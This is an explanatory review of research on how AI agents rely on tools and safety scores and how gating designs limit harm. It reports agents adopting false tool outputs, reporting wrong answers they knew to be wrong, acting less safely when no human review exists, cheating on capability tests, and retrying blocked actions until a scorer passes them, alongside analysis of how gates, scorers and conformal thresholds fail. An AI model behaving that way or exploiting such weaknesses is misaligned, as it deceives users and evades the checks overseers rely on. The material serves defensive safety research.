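Following the network roughly doubled the model's accuracy. If a tool is right more often than the agent, and the agent can't tell which disagreements the tool got wrong, the agent does best by always following the tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed with the network much more often, and its accuracy was 12 to 28 percentage points below the network's.

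Wang and Vemuri measure the accuracy lost to deference differently, by comparing the agent with a perfect chooser that gets a paper right whenever any version of the agent did. One of those versions could look up the categories of neighbouring papers. For papers whose neighbours mostly share their category, the gap between the agent and the chooser grew from 12 points at 3 billion parameters to 22 points at 7 billion. Wang and Vemuri conclude that the stronger agent left better alternatives unused. But the version with the network didn't have the lookup, so the 81 percent in the last column shows only that another tool would have worked better on those papers.

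Knowing when to distrust the network would also have been difficult. Wang and Vemuri tried to predict this from four signals, including the network's confidence and how far the neighbours agreed. The best rules they found recovered between a sixth and a third of the gap. The anomaly score wasn't among the four signals, so it's unclear how much the agents lost by not reading it.

The trend with size is also less general than it appears from the headline numbers. Nearly all of the increase occurs between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and these are small, older models. The prompt told the agents to gather evidence from tools before answering, so they called the tool partly because they were told to. Agreement with the network also varied between model families of the same size. With English instructions, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the network 98 percent of the time, OLMo-2-7B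 60 percent and Mistral-7B 53 percent. OLMo and Mistral disagreed with the network more often but were less accurate, getting 36 and 32 percent of the papers right compared with the network's 49 percent.

### Errors that the agent could have caught

Tasks that agents can often do alone give a better test of whether they recognise a tool's mistakes. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They replaced the part of the tool's output that mattered for the answer with plausible but false information. A search for Germany's chancellor, for example, might return the name of a former one. The adoption rate is how often the false information ended up in the agent's final answer.

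Five pairs of models differ mainly in size, which makes them more informative than comparisons between companies.

| Smaller and larger model | False search results adopted | False summaries adopted | False code results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 81.9%, 75.7% | 42.2%, 38.6% | 52.2%, 37.9% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, 30B and 235B | 63.1%, 57.7% | 32.5%, 35.5% | 39.4%, 19.2% |
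| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 78.9%, 66.0% | 61.4%, 22.5% | 21.0%, 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4, nano and mini | 83.4%, 72.0% | 40.5%, 23.9% | 60.4%, 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 81.4%, 77.2% | 54.9%, 28.6% | 54.6%, 58.0% |

The larger model adopted less false content in 13 of the 15 comparisons, the opposite of the trend in the paper-sorting task. But the larger models still adopted between 58 and 77 percent of the false search results.

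Adopting a false search result isn't always a mistake in judgement, because searches are meant to supply missing information. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, which counts only questions the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. False search results overrode 56.4 percent of these correct answers on average. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to the monkey Albert II after a search.

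Four frontier models did somewhat better on a set of 90 search questions. False results overrode 33.3 percent of the correct answers from Claude Sonnet 5, 34.9 percent from Grok 4.6, 36.5 percent from GPT-5.4 and 40.0 percent from Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for Sonnet runs from 14 to 55 percent, and a model counted as knowing the answer if it was right once, so some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the original 14, lost 21.3 percent of its correct answers on the full set of questions. The evidence doesn't support a simple ranking in which the most capable model best resists false results.

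A program that runs code almost never gets arithmetic wrong, while the models' own accuracy on the sums ranged from 66 to 94 percent. An agent whose answer differs from the program's should usually trust the program. A result with the wrong sign is a fairer test, because an agent can often reject it without doing the whole calculation. Agents adopted 56.3 percent of false results that kept the right sign and 14.7 percent of those with the sign reversed, so they were better at rejecting obvious errors than small ones. Agents have less reason to trust a safety score, because scorers make mistakes far more often than calculators do.

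In arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2 percent of false results that came from the code tool, but only 1.8 percent when the user stated the same number in the prompt. The conditions differed in other ways, including an instruction to use the tool, so the source of the number may not fully explain the gap. False search results had about the same effect whether they came from the tool or the prompt. An agent might therefore treat a safety score from a tool differently from one in its instructions, but these results don't show which it would trust more.

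### How much agents move with a reliability label

In one part of their study, Yang and colleagues came close to testing an advisory score. They attached reliability labels, some in words and some in numbers, to the false search results and told six models to take the labels into account.

A "Low" label reduced adoption by 4.0 percentage points compared with no label, and all six models adopted false results less often under "Low" than under "High". But the agents still adopted 70 percent of the false results marked "Low". Numerical scores had less effect than verbal labels. The agents adopted results marked 0.95 only 2.3 points more often than those marked 0.10, and this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 66.8 percent of the results marked 0.95 and 66.9 percent of those marked 0.10.

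An agent that took these numbers literally would follow nearly every result marked 0.95, and very few marked 0.10 when it had a competing answer of its own. The agents had some reason to doubt the labels, because nothing showed that they were calibrated. They weren't, since every result was false whatever its label. A company that shows its agent only a score puts the agent in a similar position, unless the company also says how often actions with that score have turned out to be harmful.

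The only pair of models from the same family shows no sign that sensitivity to a label grows with size, though one pair can't establish a trend. GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate differed by 0.9 points between "High" and "Low" labels, compared with 4.4 points for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

Mou and colleagues' guard model rated the action the agent was about to take. Its ratings were informative and had a much larger effect than reliability labels, preventing most attacks even without an explanation. Agents may respond more to a verdict on their own action than to a label on someone else's information, so we shouldn't assume that safety scores will have as weak an effect as reliability labels.

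### Reliance when the odds are known

An agent can do much better if it is told how unreliable its source is. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners. In each one, the model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or help the partner improve. The prompt gives the rules, costs and probabilities needed to calculate the choice with the lowest expected cost at every step.

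GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9 percent of the scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5 percent for Qwen3.8 27B to 81.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Luna reached 74.7 percent, so a model from a newer series doesn't necessarily use the score better.

Much of the spread comes from errors adding up over three decisions. Sol got 99.0 percent of single decisions right and Qwen got 81.0 percent. If errors were independent, Qwen would get all three decisions right 53 percent of the time (0.81³), which is close to the measured figure.

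The weaker models mostly responded to evidence, but often with the wrong amount of caution. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They adjusted in the right direction after each outcome but paid more than necessary.

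Models also paid for tests that couldn't help them. In 32 scenarios where the best first step was something other than testing a partner, Gemini paid for a test in 26 and Sonnet in 29. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result would have changed what to do next. But when Sonnet could learn about a partner only through ordinary work, it gathered too little information. In 14 of 15 scenarios where a slightly more expensive first step would have revealed who was reliable, it took the option that was cheapest at the time. A company using a scorer faces the same trade-off between immediate cost and information, because it learns how accurate the scorer is partly from what happens after its own decisions.

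Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, correctly updated for everything observed so far. The models no longer had to work out how reliable the partner was and only had to decide what to do. In the 24 scenarios they tested this way, Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Each model made one more correct decision than before.

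So a perfectly calibrated number isn't enough for every model to decide well. The models may have counted the partner's record twice, because they could still see it and the supplied probabilities already included it. Chu and Huang didn't test this explanation.

Sol's result shows that a model can use an imperfect source almost perfectly when it knows the odds and the costs, but not that Sol would notice a wrong score without that information. The scenarios state how often partners fail, whereas the agents in the search experiment had no warning that results might be false. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model in both studies, had trouble with both tasks.

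### Noticing a danger and acting on it

Recognising an error helps only if the agent acts on it. Yang and colleagues looked at the reasoning in runs where an agent had adopted a false code result. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model mentioned some conflict with the result in 96.0 percent of these runs and wrote down the correct value in 64.2 percent, but it warned the user in only 6.9 percent. The 30-billion model mentioned a conflict in 87.9 percent of its runs, wrote down the correct value in 73.0 percent, and warned the user in none.

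These percentages cover only the failures, and the larger model had about half as many. The count of conflicts also includes remarks about rounding and formatting. But a model that writes out the right answer and then reports the wrong one has the relevant knowledge.

Yang and colleagues found similar evidence inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after each had received a code result. Given one correct and one false result, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 99 percent of the time. This suggests that the information was present and the models had difficulty using it, but it isn't proof, because a classifier can pick up differences that play no part in a model's decisions. Training didn't easily solve the problem. When the researchers trained three models to prefer answers that resisted a false search result, all three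 adopted false results less often, but the rate fell by at most 4.7 points.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) measure awareness of a risk separately from the safety of the action taken. They took 157 recorded agent runs and cut each one off just before a risky decision. They then varied one feature at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could undo it, which produced 1,249 test cases. Twenty models each wrote the next thought and action. A panel of language models judged whether each thought showed awareness of the risk and, separately, whether each action was safe.

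In some cases the agent could do what the user asked without causing the harm, but in others it had to refuse, ask or suggest something else.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The frontier models were safer in both situations, but even they went wrong in roughly a third of the cases where the task couldn't be done safely. Paying a forged invoice with no real debt behind it is one such task. If the scorer wrongly gives the payment 0.9, the gate lets it through, and the only protection left is the agent's own refusal. The agents in AURA-Eval weren't given a score, so these figures measure their judgement without one. A wrong score of 0.9 could make that judgement worse by reassuring the agent that the payment is safe.

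Capability only partly explains the difference between the groups. The smaller open-weight models trained specifically for safety acted unsafely in 24.5 to 47.5 percent of all cases, compared with 36.5 to 52.0 percent for the general ones. Frontier companies also train their models to behave safely, so the table can't separate the effect of that training from that of greater capability.

Models generally acted more safely when they treated the risk as a concern in their reasoning, but the link was far from perfect. Llama-3.1-8B acted unsafely in about half of the cases where there was no safe way to do the task and it had spelled out the resulting harm in its reasoning. Overall, though, unsafe actions most often happened because the model didn't notice the risk and did as the user asked.

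The evidence about noticing is less reliable than the evidence about acting. Human annotators often disagreed about how much awareness a thought showed. The judging models matched the human verdict on awareness in 68 percent of the cases checked, and on whether the action was safe in 79 percent.

In one variation, Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had responded safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them, or 52 percent. In one scenario, models that had asked before sending customers' personal data to an outsider went ahead once the user had approved it in advance and become unavailable. Advance approval is arguably a reason to act, so not every change of this kind is a lapse. The result still suggests that an agent's caution can depend on the checks around it, so a company that relies on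 both a gate and a careful agent may not have two independent protections.

### Finding what the scorer overrates

The third ability can grow along with the other two. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in simulations such as traffic control, using rewards that differed from what the designers wanted. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one, and in some cases true performance fell suddenly once capability passed a certain point. These were small agents trained by reinforcement learning for a single task, not language models subject to a safety-score threshold.

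*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical version of the same concern. In its model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes but gives the agent a proxy reward, fixed in advance, which the agent then maximises. The paper defines a catastrophe relative to how well an agent would do with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. Such an agent is useless but does little damage, like an untrained robot that falls over, while an agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal can do much worse.

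Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true preferences the proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold V:

information ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε, where ε is a small number slightly above the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal.

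Whether a designer could supply this much information depends on the values of V, ε and p, though Marklund and colleagues argue that it could never be done. If V is 0.5, ε is one in a million and p is one in a billion, D is about 9 bits and the minimum is about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Collecting a gigabyte of information about people's preferences would be hard, but it might be possible. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that D itself could be measured in terabytes. With V at 0.5, a D of one terabyte would require ε to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

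The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so the agent can't learn from one bad result that similar ones are bad. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same value, but the groups must still be independent.

Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent under limited optimisation pressure. It starts from a base distribution over plans and shifts towards plans with a higher proxy reward, at a penalty for moving too far. With pressure λ, the probability of each plan becomes proportional to

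(its original probability) × e^(λ × proxy reward).

Suppose the office agent starts with 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 500 achieve nothing and have a proxy reward and a true value of 0. Another 499 settle genuine invoices and have a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.5. The last plan empties the account by paying a forger. It has a proxy reward of 3, because it settles many forged invoices very quickly, and a true value of −1.

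| Pressure λ | Average proxy reward | Chance of the harmful plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.1% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8.8% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 44% | −0.17 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 85% | −0.78 |

Some pressure helps because it moves the agent from useless plans to useful ones. With more pressure, the agent shifts to the harmful plan, even though the average proxy reward keeps rising.

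The theorem shows that, however little information the designer can supply, some combination of a proxy and a positive amount of pressure beats the best uninformed behaviour. It assumes that the numbers of plans and outcomes are finite, and that plans which look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them. The theorem establishes that such a combination exists but doesn't identify it, and it doesn't guarantee that a proxy already in use has a safe setting.

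Neither result is directly about a gate, which gives no extra credit for scores above τ. Marklund and colleagues also analyse rewards for outcomes rather than rules that judge actions directly. Their argument applies more closely if the company rewards the agent for results and uses a scorer that looks only at predicted outcomes, because the reward and the cut-off then form one fixed objective. Pressure is also different from capability. A very capable agent that considers two ordinary ways to pay an invoice is under less pressure than a weaker one that developers have trained for months to settle as many invoices as possible.

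Exploitation can also distort measurements of capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as success gives a higher estimate than counting it as failure, so a company that compares agents by this measure has to know which rule applies. In 2026 there were also incidents in which agents went beyond the limits of their tests. These show that capable models can find unintended routes, but they do not show how this tendency changes as models improve.

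### Why the results point in different directions

None of these experiments gave weaker and stronger agents the same safety score. The studies of paper sorting, false tool outputs and imperfect partners used other kinds of tool, so they are analogies. AURA-Eval concerns safety but has no score, and the work on exploitation concerns rewards rather than safety scores. Zhao and colleagues and Mou and colleagues gave agents ratings of their own proposed actions, but they compared ways of using the ratings rather than agents of different strengths.

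| Study | What the agent had to use | Models compared | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Vemuri | Predictions from a better-informed network | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | More deference, with no clear change above 3B |
| Yang and colleagues | False outputs, without warning | Five pairs of different sizes | Less false content adopted in 13 of 15 comparisons |
| Chu and Huang | Partners with stated odds and costs | Seven recent models | One nearly optimal, the rest well behind |
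| Shang and colleagues | Their own judgement | Twenty models | Fewer unsafe actions, but still many when no safe way existed |

The first two rows conflict less than they seem to. The small Qwen2.5 models knew less than the network, so a model that became better at using tools had good reason to defer more. The larger models in the second study could often check the tool against their own knowledge, and they caught more of its errors. If the same holds for safety scores, agents might defer more as they become more capable, until they judge better than the scorer, and then defer less. This is a guess from two different tasks, and the frontier models' lost answers suggest that any drop in deference would lag behind the agent's knowledge.

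The second and third rows differ mainly in that Sol was given its source's failure rates and the costs, while the search agents were given neither. An office agent that receives only "s = 0.9" is closer to the search agents. The company could give it the scorer's error rates for that kind of payment and the cost of each mistake. The results for Luna and Haiku show that this wouldn't be enough for every model, and even an agent that used the information perfectly might still encounter actions that the scorer overrates.

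## Which designs reduce the risk?

A company that can't stop its scorer from overrating the safety of some actions can still limit the damage. It can send doubtful actions to a person, score an action again just before it takes effect, cap the total risk of a task, or withhold the most dangerous tools. Researchers have tested versions of all four, mostly on benchmarks they built themselves.

### Asking as a third option

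A gate that can only run or block an action has to treat a payment with no amount filled in like an attempt to leak the payroll. The payment needs a question to the user, while the leak needs a refusal. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to choose between running an action, asking the user and refusing. It reads the task, the earlier steps, any notes on the user's preferences and the proposed action, and assigns the three answers probabilities p_run, p_ask and p_refuse. A fixed rule then decides:

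1. If refusing is the most probable answer, refuse.
2. Otherwise, calculate q = p_run ÷ (p_run + p_ask), and run the action if q ≥ τ.
3. If q is below τ, ask the user.

The threshold only determines whether the agent runs an action or asks first, so a company that lowers τ to reduce interruptions can't cause the agent to run an action that the model would have refused.

With τ at 0.68, Safety Sentry chose the right answer for 91 percent of 1,436 test actions. It stopped to ask on 5.1 percent of the actions it should have run, and ran 5.0 percent of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the general models tested, was right 73 percent of the time, with corresponding error rates of 13.5 and 14.8 percent. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on 7,767 examples labelled under the same rules, while the other models had only written instructions.

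Safety Sentry's rate of needless questions rose to 16.5 percent on an email service left out of its training. At that rate, a harmless 50-step task would produce about eight needless questions, enough to bring back approval fatigue. The best threshold (τ) also ranged from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for a password manager, and someone has to set it by hand for each service.

A less obvious weakness is that the rule ignores the probability of refusing unless refusing is the most probable answer. Suppose the probabilities for a payment are 0.45 for running, 0.15 for asking and 0.40 for refusing. The rule calculates q = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, so the payment runs without a question, although the model came close to refusing it. A company could fix this by also having the agent ask whenever p_refuse is above some modest level.

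### Optimising instead of filtering

When an agent has several candidates to choose from, a cut-off wastes information, because it treats all candidates on the same side of the line alike. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, replace the cut-off with an optimisation. Their system chooses between written answers to a prompt, with a refusal to fall back on. Each candidate i has a helpfulness M_i and a risk Δ_i, both measured relative to the refusal. The system chooses probabilities π_i that

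maximise Σ π_i M_i, subject to Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T,

where T is a risk budget, and then draws an answer with those probabilities.

They compared this rule with simpler ones on 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Every rule used the same risk scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, so any difference in results comes from the rule. A separate language model rated the safe answers from 1 to 3 for how informative they were.

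| Rule | Requests given a safe answer | Average chance of an unsafe answer | Quality of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop answers with risk above 0.5, pick the most helpful | 284 | 18.0% | 2.02 |
| Drop answers with risk above 0.1, pick the most helpful | 338 or 392 | 10.9% | not given |
| Pick the lowest risk | 436 | 15.7% | 1.99 |
| Optimise, T = −2 | 419 | 15.5% | 2.11 |
| Optimise, T = −5 | 436 | 1.1% | 2.01 |

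The first two columns of figures can differ because one counts a single selected answer per request, while the other averages over all the answers a rule might give.

Optimising gave 419 safe answers in Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's tests. They report this as 81 more than the best filter's 338, but their table lists 392 for the strictest filter, which would reduce the gain to 27. Picking the lowest-risk answer gave more safe answers than either method, but with slightly lower quality. The choice of T matters at least as much as the optimisation. With T at 0, the optimising rule gave only 262 safe answers, fewer than the filter set at 0.5.

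A further problem with limiting the average risk of an agent's actions is that the agent can still take a large risk occasionally. If the limit is 2 percent, the office agent could, one time in ten, make a payment that has a 20 percent chance of being forged, provided it did something harmless the other nine times. A cut-off would block that payment every time.

The paper's main formulation makes this worse because its risk scores are logarithms of probabilities. In an even mix of one answer that is 90 percent likely to be harmful and another with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the average risk is 45 percent. Averaging the logarithms instead gives the equivalent of about 0.1 percent, so the very safe answer appears to cancel out the dangerous one. A company that uses this design for payments should average the probabilities themselves and exclude any action above a fixed risk before optimising.

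Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also prove that if every risk score is within ε of its true value, lowering T by 2ε keeps the true total within the original budget. The margin is 2ε because the scores of the candidate and the refusal can each be off by ε. This result covers small errors in every score, but not the occasional large error that an agent searching through many actions is likely to find.

### Checking at more than one moment

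An action can be safe when the agent proposes it and dangerous by the time it takes effect. For example, a robot might have permission to carry a knife to a basket, and a person might then put a hand in the basket. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places three gates around a robot arm controlled by a language model. A task gate checks the user's instruction before any planning. An action gate checks each proposed movement. A commit gate pauses a long movement just before the robot opens its gripper or pours a liquid, and checks again using current camera images.

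Each gate has its own threshold. The input to the language model that plans the movements shows whether a gate blocked a movement, but not the score. Zhu and colleagues ran 92 simulated tasks three times with each model. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention.

| Model controlling the robot | Harmful runs without and with LEASH | Safe and successful runs without and with LEASH |
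|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 79.0%, 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 72.1%, 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 75.0%, 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | 23.2%, 51.1% |

The improvement is large, but the gates may not be responsible for all of it. LEASH also gives the planning model 13 written safety rules, which the models without LEASH didn't receive. The task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves. The rules alone might account for much of the gain, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test them without the gates because of the cost.

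The action and commit gates were reportedly right at least 98 percent of the time, and usually more than 99 percent. But only actions that had run could be labeled, so these figures are the share of approved actions that were safe. A gate that approved everything would also score well if the planner seldom proposed anything harmful. How often the gates blocked safe actions is unknown. There is some sign that LEASH hinders tasks with several rounds of instructions. On these tasks, Astra caused no harm with or without LEASH, but its safe success rate fell from 67 to 49 percent with it.

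Zhu and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for tasks and actions but to 0.3 for the commit gate, which makes the check on irreversible operations the most lenient. If the scores meant the same thing at each gate, the cost rule would make that check the strictest.

A commit gate could close the loophole that let the office agent put a forger's account on file and leave the nightly payment run to send the money. The gate would check the payment itself before the money was released, and the scorer's input would include the new account number.

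### Why several scorers may be little better than one

All three LEASH gates use the same decision model and the same 13 rules, so a hazard the model fails to detect can pass all three. An extra scorer helps less when its mistakes overlap more with those of the others.

Suppose two scorers each miss a share m of harmful actions, and the gate blocks an action if either objects. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

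m² + ρm(1 − m).

If an action must pass two scorers and each misses 10 percent of harmful actions, the share that gets past both is 1 percent if their misses are independent, 5.5 percent if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 10 percent if they always miss the same actions. The second scorer can also add false blocks. If each scorer wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless actions and these errors are independent, together they wrongly block almost 10 percent.

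Averaging scores has a similar limit. If n scorers have errors with variance σ² and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n].

If the correlation between scorers' errors is 0.5, averaging two scorers reduces the error variance by a quarter, averaging ten reduces it by 45 percent, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half.

Overlap between the scorers' mistakes matters more when an agent tries again after a block, because the unsafe proposals that eventually pass are the ones that every scorer gets wrong. Two language models reading the same invoice probably miss many of the same problems. A language model that reads the invoice and a program that compares the account number with the bank's records are more likely to make different mistakes, because they use different information.

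### One risk budget for a whole task

Separate checks on each step can still approve a plan whose total risk is too high. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give the whole task one budget. Every completed step has a cost, based partly on fixed rules about tools and sensitive data and partly on a language model's judgement. Before each new step, their system, TAS, does the following:

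1. It subtracts the costs so far from the budget.
2. It samples several outputs that the agent might produce for the proposed action, and scores the cost of each.
3. It averages the worst of these costs, giving the highest the most weight.
4. If this average fits within the remaining budget, the step runs. Otherwise, TAS rejects the step and the agent tries another.
5. If the retries fail, typically after three, TAS ends the task with a safe response.

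Looking at the worst outcomes (the tail) matters when disasters are rare. A £4,000 invoice with a 0.4 percent chance of being forged has an average loss of £16, but the average loss over the worst 5 percent of outcomes is £320. If the system counts £320 for each invoice instead of £16, a batch of 50 invoices uses up the budget much sooner.

On one benchmark, TAS reduced the average success rate of attacks in the user's own prompt from 77 to 45 percent, and of attacks planted in outside text from 49 to 30 percent. Task completion without attacks stayed about the same. On AgentDojo, TAS reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5 to 3.9 percent. Its results vary too much between benchmarks to rely on it alone.

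Pan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With GPT-5.2, attacks in the prompt succeeded 48 percent of the time against the full system, 78 percent when it used the ordinary average instead of the tail, and 81 percent without the shared budget. These figures suggest that both parts help, but both reduced versions did worse than no defence at all, where the rate was 70 percent. They must have differed from the undefended agent in some other way, so the contribution of each part is uncertain.

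Sampling is a weak way to find rare events. If TAS draws 20 samples, it has less than an 8 percent chance of seeing an outcome that happens 0.4 percent of the time, and it would need about 750 samples for a 95 percent chance. The samples also vary only what the agent might write and not whether the supplier is honest, so a forgery that the scorer can't detect looks low-risk in every sample.

The budget can also block long tasks. If the budget is 20, near the value Pan and colleagues recommend, and every harmless step uses 0.5, a 50-step task exhausts the budget after 40 steps.

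### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

None of these designs comes with a promise about how many harmful actions will pass. Conformal risk control, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), can provide one under a strict assumption. To limit missed harms, the company would:

1. Collect n harmful actions that played no part in building the scorer, and score them.
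2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α.
3. Count, for each possible τ, how many of the n actions would pass. Call this number k.
4. Set τ to the lowest value at which (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

If there are 99 harmful actions and α is 5 percent, k can be at most 4. DreamGuard sets its threshold by applying the same count to false blocks.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old actions and the new one is equally likely. If so, the new harmful action is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. To pass, it has to score higher than the fifth-highest of the original 99, which puts it among the top five of the 100. The chance of that is at most 5 percent. The guarantee holds however bad the scorer is, but a bad scorer needs a τ so high that few useful actions pass.

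The method can also limit money lost, or any other loss that has a maximum B and never increases when τ rises. The company chooses the lowest τ at which the total loss on the n test actions, plus B, is no more than α × (n + 1), where α is the average loss it will accept per action. If a single loss can reach £4,000 and α is £10, the company needs at least 399 test actions, even if none of them causes a loss.

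As Nguyen and Tran-Thanh point out, conformal methods calibrate decisions for a population of cases, not for each prompt, so their guarantee applies only to the average. A system with a 5 percent miss rate could miss 41 percent of the most professional tenth of forgeries and 1 percent of the rest.

An agent that adapts to the gate breaks the exchangeability assumption. If it rewrites a blocked payment until one version passes, that version reaches the bank because of its high score, so it isn't equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Training also breaks the assumption, because the kinds of harmful action that pass the gate become more common.

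After every round of training, the company could freeze the agent, collect new harmful proposals from it and recalculate the threshold τ. To cover retries, it could treat all attempts at one payment as a single test case. But an agent's later attempts depend on which earlier ones the gate blocked, so the company would have to rerun the agent at each threshold it considered.

### Rejecting an action that might be disastrous

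In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way to bound the probability of harm that can allow for changing behaviour. A system may have several plausible theories of the world that predict different outcomes for an action, and averaging over them can hide one under which the action is disastrous. They therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and reject the action if the probability of harm under that theory exceeds a limit.

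Suppose the office agent wants to pay a supplier's new account, and the evidence leaves three theories.

| Theory | Probability after the evidence | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| A clerk mistyped the number | 0.08 | 5% | 0.004 |
| A forger controls the supplier's email | 0.02 | 95% | 0.019 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, or 2.4 percent. One version of the proposal instead picks the theory with the largest product, which is the forger theory, and uses its 95 percent chance of harm as the estimate. Once the evidence makes the true theory the most probable, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm, so the chosen theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. This version assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed process, which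 guarantees that the true theory will eventually become the most probable.

Another version drops that assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its original probability as the system collects evidence. If the true theory started at 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, the system can keep every theory whose probability is still at least 0.05 percent and use the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts. The observations may depend on the agent's earlier actions, as long as the theories describe that dependence.

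Both versions require that the true theory is among those considered and that the system calculates the probabilities correctly. A language model acting as a scorer is unlikely to meet either condition exactly. The bound can also be very conservative, because for almost any payment there is some theory with a probability of 0.05 percent under which the payment is fraudulent.

Bengio and colleagues tried the idea on a toy problem in which an agent chooses between slot-machine arms and a bad choice can cause an explosion. They leave open how to make it practical for large systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and other colleagues, proposes building a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that could supply such estimates and act as a guardrail for other systems. This is a research plan, so there is still no evidence that the bound would work on an office agent.

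### Taking tools away

An agent can't misuse a payment tool that it doesn't have. In Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, the agent receives only the tools it needs for its next step, and gets a risky one only after a trusted source has authorised its use. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, relies on a description of each tool: what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorisation it requires. At every step, the system looks for the route to the goal with the lowest

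number of steps + λ × (total risk of the tools).

Risk is 0 for a tool that only reads, 1 for one that makes a reversible change, and 4 for one that sends, deletes, shares or pays. A one-step shortcut through a high-risk tool has a penalty of 1 + 4λ, and a three-step route through harmless tools has a penalty of 3. The system therefore chooses the longer route when λ is above 0.5. If the chosen route needs a risky tool without authorisation, the system hides that tool and offers one that can obtain the authorisation, such as a request for confirmation. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

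Iyer and Babu tested the method with 240 planted instructions and a simulated agent that obeyed every instruction it could. The attacks always succeeded when all tools were visible, and succeeded 25 percent of the time when the agent received only the tools for its next step, regardless of the tools' risk. With risk-aware gating, no attacks succeeded and the agent still completed all its tasks. When seven language models replaced the simulated agent, the attack success rates in these last two conditions were again 25 percent and zero.

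The hand-set weights matter less than they seem to. (Iyer and Babu justify 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium ones, but 3 would also work.) The attack success rate was zero at every λ they tried, because the authorisation rule hides the tools whatever the weights are. But a badly chosen λ means the agent completes fewer tasks. At λ = 0.5, the agent failed half of the tasks that needed authorisation, because the system kept choosing a forbidden shortcut.

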